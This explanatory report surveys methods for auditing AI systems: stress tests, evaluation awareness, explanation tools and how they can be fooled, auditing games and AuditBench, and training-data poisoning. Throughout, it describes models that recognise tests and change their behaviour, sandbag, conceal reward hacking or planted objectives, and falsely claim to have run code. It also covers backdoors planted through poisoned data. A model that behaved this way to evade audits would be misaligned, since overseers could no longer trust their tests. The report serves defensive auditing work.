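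ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). But all 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, ChatGPT Health made this mistake in none of its 128 responses.

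Pooling the two tests would reduce the rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool fails in real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. Sixteen versions of the same asthma attack are also much closer to one independent observation than to 16. The result is still a serious warning about emergencies where the urgency depends on how an illness is developing.

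Changing one detail at a time also revealed a strange failure that an overall rate would have hidden. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description included only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

The test made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels of urgency, although ordinary users get advice in sentences. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the study with 17 scenarios, compared forced choices with free-text answers, and attributed part of the measured failure to the format. The shop should test its assistant in the chat window customers use, because a multiple-choice version might have a different failure rate.

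### Models that recognise a test

A stress test can only predict failures in real use if the model behaves the same way in both. Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, or do something harmful because it expects no real consequences.

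Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of 413 tests from transcripts of 333 real interactions. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and turned the answers into a score. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real interaction, which would be 50% for a model that was guessing. The results ranged from 76% to 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and newer models from the same company did better than older ones.

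These figures measure what models can do when asked, but a model in ordinary use may never consider whether it is being tested. Asking can also make a model more suspicious, though this distorts the measure only if the effect differs between tests and real interactions.

The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more scattered. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. They also cite Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on some tests.

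The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* collects more recent cases. According to the post, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and called test scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". The post also says an inspection of Claude Mythos's internal activity indicated that the model was recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning. If that account is accurate, testers can't rule out evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes.

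*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys possible remedies, including making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and suppressing models' awareness that they are being tested. To make tests more realistic, testers need to know which clues reveal a test to the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes collecting real deployment tasks to separate clues in the task from clues in the surrounding environment.

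Realistic test data is hard to produce. OpenAI has proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in this way, but the identity of the model that wrote the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how much the conversation seemed like a test.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a way to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers trained a model to write code with type hints (optional labels for data) during tests but not in real use. They then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity, which made it act during tests as if it were in real use. The method requires white-box access, which the shop has because its model is open-weight. However, the researchers had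 trained the awareness into the model, and awareness that develops naturally may be harder to suppress.

A model has little obvious reason to treat spelling mistakes differently in a test, but the shop can check by grading a random sample of live conversations and comparing the results with the stress test. If the model fails on 8% of misspelt questions in the test and 12% in live use, the test is unrealistic in some way, whether or not the model recognised it as a test. This check works only for common failures. If a model misbehaved once in 100,000 conversations, and only when it took them to be real, a sample of 500 would have about a 0.5% chance of including a case.

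## Explainability audits

A stress test could show that the shop's assistant refuses more refunds in some postcodes than in others. The cause might be the postcode itself or something correlated with it, such as the kind of goods people order there. In an explainability audit, auditors try to tell these causes apart by examining why the model gives its outputs.

Some audits explain single decisions. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision, and a counterfactual explanation finds a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Other audits look for hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. An auditor can often explain single decisions with black-box access, but inspecting weights and activations requires white-box access.

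### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

If the shop asked its assistant why it refused a refund, the answer might not be what caused the refusal. The assistant would probably give a sensible reason, such as a late return, but it writes that reason the same way it writes any other text.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if the model can bypass those steps.

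A common test is to ask a model the same question twice and add a hint the second time, such as a remark that a colleague thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies in which models frequently omitted such hints, and another in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, though most refund requests are probably too easy to require it.

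A model's internal activity can reveal more than its written reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes used before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the full reasoning, and probes used afterward did better.

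### Dividing a refusal between income and postcode

Suppose the assistant gives every refund request a refusal score, and one customer's request scores 50. The shop wants to know how much of this comes from the customer's estimated income and how much from the postcode. It calculates the score four times: with both features, with only income, with only the postcode, and with neither. When it leaves a feature out, it substitutes a typical customer's value.

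| Customer's own details included | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Income only | 30 |
| Postcode only | 40 |
| Both | 50 |

The postcode adds 30 points if the shop includes it first, but only 20 if income is already there. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. For feature i out of n features, it is:

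φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when the model gets the customer's own values for those features only. With two features, each of the two possible orders has a weight of one half:

- Income: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 40) = 15
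- Postcode: ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 30) = 25

The two values add up to 40, which is the difference between this customer's score and the typical customer's. With 30 features there would be more than a billion sets to try, so auditors estimate the values from a sample of sets. SHAP is a popular tool for this. LIME, another popular tool, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them.

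The calculation shows that the model uses the postcode, which raised this customer's score more than income did. The exact split between them is partly a convention. Income alone adds 20 points and the postcode alone adds 30, but together they add only 40, and the formula divides the 10 points of overlap equally. Choosing a different typical customer as the baseline would also change the numbers.

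Counterfactuals can give a different impression of the same decision. If the assistant refuses requests that score above 35, this customer would have got the refund with a typical postcode (a score of 30) but not with a typical income (40). If it refuses only requests that score above 45, either change would have been enough.

None of this proves discrimination, because the 25 points don't show whether the shop has a good reason to use the postcode, such as frequent parcel theft in the area, or whether the postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Removing the postcode might not help. If the model used the delivery depot instead, the postcode's value would fall to zero, but the same people would still be refused. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier arguments that such explanations can never settle whether a classifier is unfair, and that correlated variables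 make bias hard to detect even in a fully transparent model.

The shop can get better evidence by rerunning past requests with only the postcode changed. If the assistant refuses 120 of 1,000 requests with one postcode and 180 of the same requests with another, the postcode caused the difference. To find out who is harmed, the shop would still have to compare refusal rates between groups of customers, which requires information about them that it may not have. A bounty hunter with one account and a few orders could not run either comparison.

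### How a biased model can get an innocent explanation

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can make SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations. Both tools query the model with artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. For example, changing one detail at random might produce a teenager with 30 years of work experience. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such inputs. They used it to build a system that sent real people's data to a biased model and artificial data to a harmless one, so the explanations mostly described the harmless model.

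They tested this on data about criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. The biased model based its decisions only on race for the first two datasets and only on gender for the third. The harmless model used a single unrelated feature. The table shows how often the explanation shifted importance away from race or gender, and how often the system disguised against SHAP still made the same decision as the biased model.

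| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions, SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Bias was harder to hide from SHAP than from LIME. Hiding it from LIME changed none of the model's decisions, but hiding it from SHAP changed up to a quarter of them, so the developer had to give up some of the bias to hide the rest.

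The attack requires someone who controls the model and expects an audit. A company that sold the shop a ready-made refund scorer might have a reason to use it, though the shop itself would not. The shop would do better to test such a product on real requests than on randomly altered ones, because the attack failed when the second classifier could not tell artificial inputs from real data. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes modifying the explanation tools to defend against the attack.

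### Games with a planted secret

Explaining individual refusals won't reveal a behaviour that no one has triggered yet. Inspecting a model's internals might, and researchers test this by planting a secret behaviour in a model and asking someone to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this an auditing game and describes the usual measure, which is how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it.

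In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in the scoring to get high scores in training, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. The teams had different levels of access to the model, and three of the four found the objective. This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of better access from the effect of the teams' skill.

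A later game used models that sandbag, or deliberately perform badly on tests. Black-box access was not enough for the investigators to identify them. Several methods that examine the models' internals looked promising afterwards, when the investigators already knew which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this is weak evidence that those methods would have worked during the game. The game had one team of investigators and ten models, and the team could not repeat it once they knew the answers.

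### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved the problem of repeating audits by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Half learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. The researchers then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour. Half of the models were trained only on examples of hiding it, while the other half were also trained to avoid responses that disclosed it, which made them harder to catch.

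The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set the model's general instructions and chat with it, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. Some of the extra tools needed no access to internals:

- Prefilling lets the investigator write the start of the model's reply.
- User sampling makes the model write the next user message instead of a reply.
- Text completion removes the chat format and makes the model continue a piece of raw text.
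- Petri, an automated auditing program, supplied transcripts of 50 conversations with the model.

The first three also came in an automated version, in which another AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies. The remaining tools used the model's internals:

- Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that people can label, such as references to AI regulation.
- The logit lens shows which words the model is leaning towards partway through its calculation.
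- Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Steering vectors are patterns added to the activations to push the model towards honesty or, in a second version, towards confession.

The investigator worked on each model 16 times with each configuration and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

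| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |

Automated text completion, the best tool, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. A likely reason for the gap is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when it continues raw text.

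The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. For the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above that of ordinary chat.

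These rates are also generous, because a real auditor who made ten guesses would have to investigate nine wrong ones, and because the researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Some tools that produced relevant evidence still didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found three main causes.

The investigator often failed to use its tools properly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. When it could write the start of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The automated versions of the tools did better because they didn't rely on the investigator to write good prompts.

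Tools could also distract the investigator. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with ordinary chat. In half of the runs with summaries, it used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised in runs with ordinary chat. With the summaries, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

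Finally, the investigator could see a clue and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

When the investigator did follow up a clue, its success rate could rise sharply. With ordinary chat, it found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it found the bias in 8 of 16. Activation oracles still did better, with 14, and two of the automated black-box tools reached 15.

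Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still reports no clear gains for investigating agents from current internal tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses audits of 163 models with planted biases to measure separately how much relevant information a tool reveals and how well the agent investigates with it. This should help show whether to improve the tools or the investigators.

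Evidence from a model's internals can also make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 policy passages, using different sets of evidence. The model cited about ten items per report instead of four when it had evidence from another model's internals, but human reviewers found its claims less well tied to the passage (3.25 out of 5, compared with 4.52).

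Yoo then replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different passage. The model still cited almost ten items per report. In 39 of the 60 reports, reviewers judged the content largely correct but the use of evidence seriously wrong, and only three of those reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. A larger model might detect the mismatch more often, but the result is still a good reason to check an audit report's citations before trusting it.

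### Fine-tuning as a test

White-box access also allows an auditor to retrain part of the model, which may reveal behaviours that prompts miss. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 replies each, could not distinguish these models from normal ones.

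The researchers then fine-tuned each model on obvious examples of the bad behaviour, but allowed only a small share of its parameters to change. Models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the normal ones. If too many parameters could change, every model learned the behaviour, and if too few could, none did. Changing 3% to 10% of the parameters worked best for most behaviours.

The method also separated seven smaller AuditBench models from the original model they were built on. All seven had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the combination on which nearly every tool had failed with the Llama models. The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted in a Qwen model, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of its trainable parameters free to change, the Qwen model reached 64% of the score that it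 reached with all of them free. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the model was not known to do, the figure was zero.

This approach looks promising for the shop's trigger phrase because the auditor doesn't need to know what sets off the behaviour. The shop could compare its assistant with the open-weight model it started from, but it would have to guess what the trigger does. Training the assistant on customer-service transcripts might itself change how quickly it learns. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

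### A blinded test on clinical models

Models that use a fixed list of inputs are much easier to audit through queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to build eight models that predict death or disability. They made 24 flawed copies, each with one of three flaws: a group of patients whose risk was set too low, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were flawed. It could run calculations and request predictions, but had no access to the internals of the flawed models.

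Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 cases, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw Astra missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script the researchers wrote for this test found all 24. They wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the test doesn't measure how well it would find a kind of flaw it wasn't told about.

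False alarms were the main weakness. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find.

The auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. On the models without planted flaws, it still listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six. An auditor like this is therefore better at locating a serious flaw than at confirming that a model has none. A company could have a program check each reported problem before a person reads it.

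Astra also wrote a simplified formula for each model. The formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, but they typically had 128 terms. A doctor could test such an explanation but would struggle to learn anything from reading it.

In an earlier study of small simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), the same researchers tested whether seeing the weights helped. One network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. When Astra had a tool for running calculations, it found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. When it had the weights but not the tool, it found the group in at most two of three runs.

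### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. Nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss backdoors and other rare failures. With queries alone, they also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. White-box access allows stronger attacks, fine-tuning and inspection of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

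The clinical results seem to contradict them because those models took only 25 inputs. A computer can quickly check all 2,300 ways to choose three inputs out of 25, whereas the three-word trigger in the earlier example has a trillion possibilities. Queries can therefore be enough to audit a small prediction model and still have almost no chance of finding a backdoor in a language model.

AuditBench is a more serious challenge, because its best tools were black-box tools used on a large language model. But these tools require more access than customers have, since someone typing into the shop's chat window can't write the start of the assistant's reply, remove the chat format or change the assistant's general instructions. Even the 35.5% result for ordinary chat came from an investigator that could set those instructions, so a bounty hunter would probably do worse. Also, none of AuditBench's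 14 behaviours depended on a secret phrase.

An auditor with white-box access can also query the model, and so can still use every black-box tool. The AuditBench results are therefore a reason not to rely on internal tools alone, but they don't justify refusing auditors white-box access. The fine-tuning results support Casper and colleagues more directly, because fine-tuning distinguished models that prompting could not.

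The case for interpretability is weaker at present. One argument is that if no classifier can tell from a model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, this is strong evidence that the model won't pander to the user's politics. The test works only when the information is absent from the activations. If a customer's postcode is written in a refund request, for example, a probe would probably find it whether or not the model's decision depended on it.

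*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues instead that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. Black-box methods work on any kind of model, and their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The shop's rerun of past requests, for example, directly measures the decisions customers would get.

Casper and colleagues warned that black-box results can depend heavily on how the auditor sets up the test. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking in AI coding agents and scored it from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model records of the agent's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score for one pair of models rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Much of the effect remained when they supplied only the benchmark's abstract. Giving the auditing model an unrelated codebase lowered another pair's score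 from 4.8 to 1.3. The agents under test had not changed, so a company should compare such scores only when the set-up is identical.

Developers often worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through a controlled interface that never releases the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. The shop doesn't have this problem, since anyone can already download the model it started from.

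For the shop, the most useful extra access may be to its own records. Shapley values and reruns can show that the assistant uses the postcode, but not whether it learned to do so from past staff decisions, from the broker's transcripts or from the original model. The shop could rerun the requests on the original model to see whether the bias was already there. If it wasn't, the shop would have to look at the transcripts.

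## Audits of the training data supply chain

Auditors of a training data supply chain check where the data came from and on what terms, who could have changed it on the way, and what it contains. They start from the data rather than from the finished model, as explainability auditors do. For the shop, this is the best way to find out how the postcode got into its refund decisions, and it also lets the shop examine the poisoned transcripts directly.

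Besides its transcripts, the shop depends on data it never handled. The publisher of its open-weight model used a huge amount of general text for pretraining, the long first stage of training. A developer who publishes a model's weights may not publish the data. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

### The steps of an audit

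Auditors begin with an inventory of every dataset, including its version, its supplier, the date it arrived and everyone who could edit it. They then trace each dataset to its origin. The shop's broker may have bought transcripts from other brokers, so the shop should ask for names and contracts. For text from the web, it helps to know whether strangers could post on the page. The auditors also record each dataset's licence, which sets the terms for using the data.

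Cryptographic hashes show whether anyone has altered a file. A hash is a short string that a program computes from the file, and changing a single letter produces a different string. If the broker supplies a hash when it exports the transcripts, the shop can recompute it just before training and compare the two. A digital signature adds evidence of who issued the hash. Neither detects poisoning that happened before the broker exported the transcripts.

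Hashes matter even more when a dataset is a list of links, because whoever controls a web address can change the content there. Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired addresses that appear in such lists. LAION, a non-profit that publishes lists of links to images with captions, then calculated hashes for the images in its largest dataset so that users could detect substituted images (LAION, 2024).

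Next, software checks every document for duplicates, personal data, illegal material, and odd phrases that recur in one supplier's files but hardly anywhere else. People read a random sample to catch problems that the software has no rule for.

If one source looks suspicious, the auditors can train a small model with it and another without it, then compare them. This works well for the postcode bias. If only the model trained on the broker's transcripts refuses more refunds in certain postcodes, the bias probably came from the broker. It is a poor test for a backdoor, because the two models would behave alike until somebody used the trigger. The testers would do better to take their prompts from the suspect documents, which may contain the trigger.

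### Missing and wrong licences

In the best-known licence audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. They gathered every licence stated for each dataset on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data itself, not just the accompanying code.

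One audit found that more than 70% of dataset licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. The researchers searched for the missing licences and cut the unspecified share from over 72% to 30%, so much of the information existed somewhere. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

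*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from datasets to the models trained on them and the applications built on those models. Of the 1,015 datasets it checked in chains where every label was permissive, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, which the licences require people to pass on. Even when a dataset had both the text and a copyright notice, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. By contrast, 74% of the applications on GitHub had complete licensing documents of their own.

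A missing text file is a smaller fault than a false licence, so the 96.5% doesn't show that licensing has become worse since 2023. Licence faults can lead to a lawsuit without making a model less safe, but they suggest that a security auditor can't expect much from the available records. If most developers lose a copyright notice from one step to the next, few will have kept a list of everyone who could edit the data.

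### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Another 2023 audit examined the contents of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion image links with captions that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December, the Stanford Internet Observatory published David Thiel's report on child sexual abuse images in the dataset, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

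Thiel's team could not legally view such images to verify them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Researchers in this position often compare the images' perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images. These hashes are fingerprints that stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. The investigation found 1,008 links that still worked. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) noted that the investigation had covered only a subset of the files, so there were likely thousands more.

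LAION withdrew the dataset, then released a cleaned version in August 2024. It compared the dataset's image and link hashes with 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child protection organisations and 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008. LAION calls this number an upper bound and says claims of many thousands are therefore wrong.

But that upper bound covers only images already on those lists. The two organisations' hashes account for at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. If 16.2 million hashes missed that many images found by a single investigation, they could easily have missed others that nobody had looked for.

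LAION had also filtered the dataset before its first release, and it concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough. Most of the matched images had scored above 0.95 on an automatic measure of unsafe content. For the cleaned version, LAION therefore removed every link above that score whose text also contained suspicious keywords. It removed about 65 million links this way, or 29,000 for each known match. Filters can detect material that isn't on a list of known images, but they discard far more than matching against the list, which removes very little by mistake.

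Dataset size also limits newer audits. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, for signs that the owners object to AI training. The researchers lacked the storage and computing power to study the whole dataset, so they used the English part of two smaller versions, the larger of which has 128 million images, or 1% of the whole. A sample of that size is large enough for studying something common, but a random 1% of LAION-5B would have included only about 22 of the 2,236 links.

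### How many poisoned documents are enough

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of a data poisoning attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, which would mean an impractical amount of text for a large model.

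In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained three models with each combination of settings. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

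The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage at which the shop's transcripts enter the model. They used poisoned examples to make Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful questions after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as leaking private data.

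Two studies tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference that needs no trigger, favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

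| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million to 13 billion | 600 million to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Attacker's command after a trigger | Preference for one company |
| Poison in the results below | 250 documents | 0.1% of the training data | 0.1% of the training data |
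| Effect after later clean training, smallest model | Not tested | 13.1% of prompts | 7.4 percentage points |
| Effect after later clean training, largest model | Not tested | 92.7% of prompts | 2.6 percentage points |

Hu and colleagues' percentages are for a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests. They give the share of prompts for which the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A rare trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would encounter it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

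Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiment and less vulnerable in Graf and colleagues'. The type of poison may explain the difference. A general preference can show up in any conversation, so ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to change it. A backdoor stays inactive while the model trains on data without the trigger, so that training doesn't correct it. The two teams also used different training methods and mostly different model sizes, so other explanations are possible.

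The new results also show that 250 documents is not a universal threshold. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% of the data corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure is uncertain, because it comes from a single training run, and in a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents the trigger worked on 0.8% of prompts.

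A few hundred poisoned transcripts could plausibly change the behaviour of the shop's agent in a simple way, though it is less clear that they could teach it a complicated fraud. However, the shop adds its transcripts in the last stage of training, so no later training on clean data would weaken the effect.

The shop's ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the overall drop in a model's quality depends on the share of its data that is poisoned, which is tiny here. Even with 0.1% of the data poisoned, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

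### Looking for 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose the shop has 100 million transcripts, of which 250 are poisoned, and an auditor who would recognise a poisoned one on sight reads a random sample of 10,000. Each transcript has a 1 in 400,000 chance of being poisoned, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/400,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned transcript, the auditor would need to read about 1.2 million transcripts. At 30 seconds each, this would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Auditors would also miss some poisoned transcripts. If they recognised only one in ten, they would need to read about 12 million transcripts.

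An AI model could read all 100 million transcripts, but if it wrongly flagged one clean transcript in a thousand, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms alongside at most 250 real findings.

Sampling works much better for common problems. The shop could take 1,000 past refund requests from each of two postcodes and compare how often staff refused them. If staff refused 12% in one postcode and 18% in the other, the difference would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the shop would almost certainly notice it. The assistant may well have learned the bias from those decisions, but the shop would still have to find out why staff made them.

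Rare poisoned transcripts are easier to find when auditors know which source to suspect. If all 250 came from one website that supplied 50,000 transcripts, a sample of about 600 from that site would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if there were 2,000 such sources and the auditors had no reason to suspect any of them, taking 600 from each would bring the total back to 1.2 million. Auditors can therefore use the smaller sample only when the inventory's record of who could have written or changed each source gives them reason to suspect a particular one.

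The shop can also drop risky sources altogether, such as a website where anyone can post. This removes any poison from that site, including poison an auditor would not have recognised. The shop also loses some useful transcripts, but that is probably worthwhile if the site supplied only a small share. Graf and colleagues suggest less drastic measures, such as treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing two copies of the same page for changes.

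Source control also has limits. A reputable broker may have scraped the same websites, or one of its contractors may have planted the poison, so the shop should find out how the broker collected the transcripts before relying on the broker's signature.

### Filters, tracing and tests of the trained model

Developers already filter web text heavily, mainly to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues simulated malicious comments on real web pages and put the pages through the filters that had produced an existing open dataset. Only 5.5% of the pages survived with malicious comments, but only 7.2% survived with their original comments, so the filters hardly distinguished between the two. When they included the earlier stages, the researchers estimated that 0.13% of all web pages could carry a malicious comment into the training data, about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes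 to the same dataset.

Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, this removed crude poison such as gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Rewriting might therefore stop the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but it would be a weak defence against poison that reads like normal prose. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about filters that look for odd text, because neither their poison nor their most effective trigger looked unusual.

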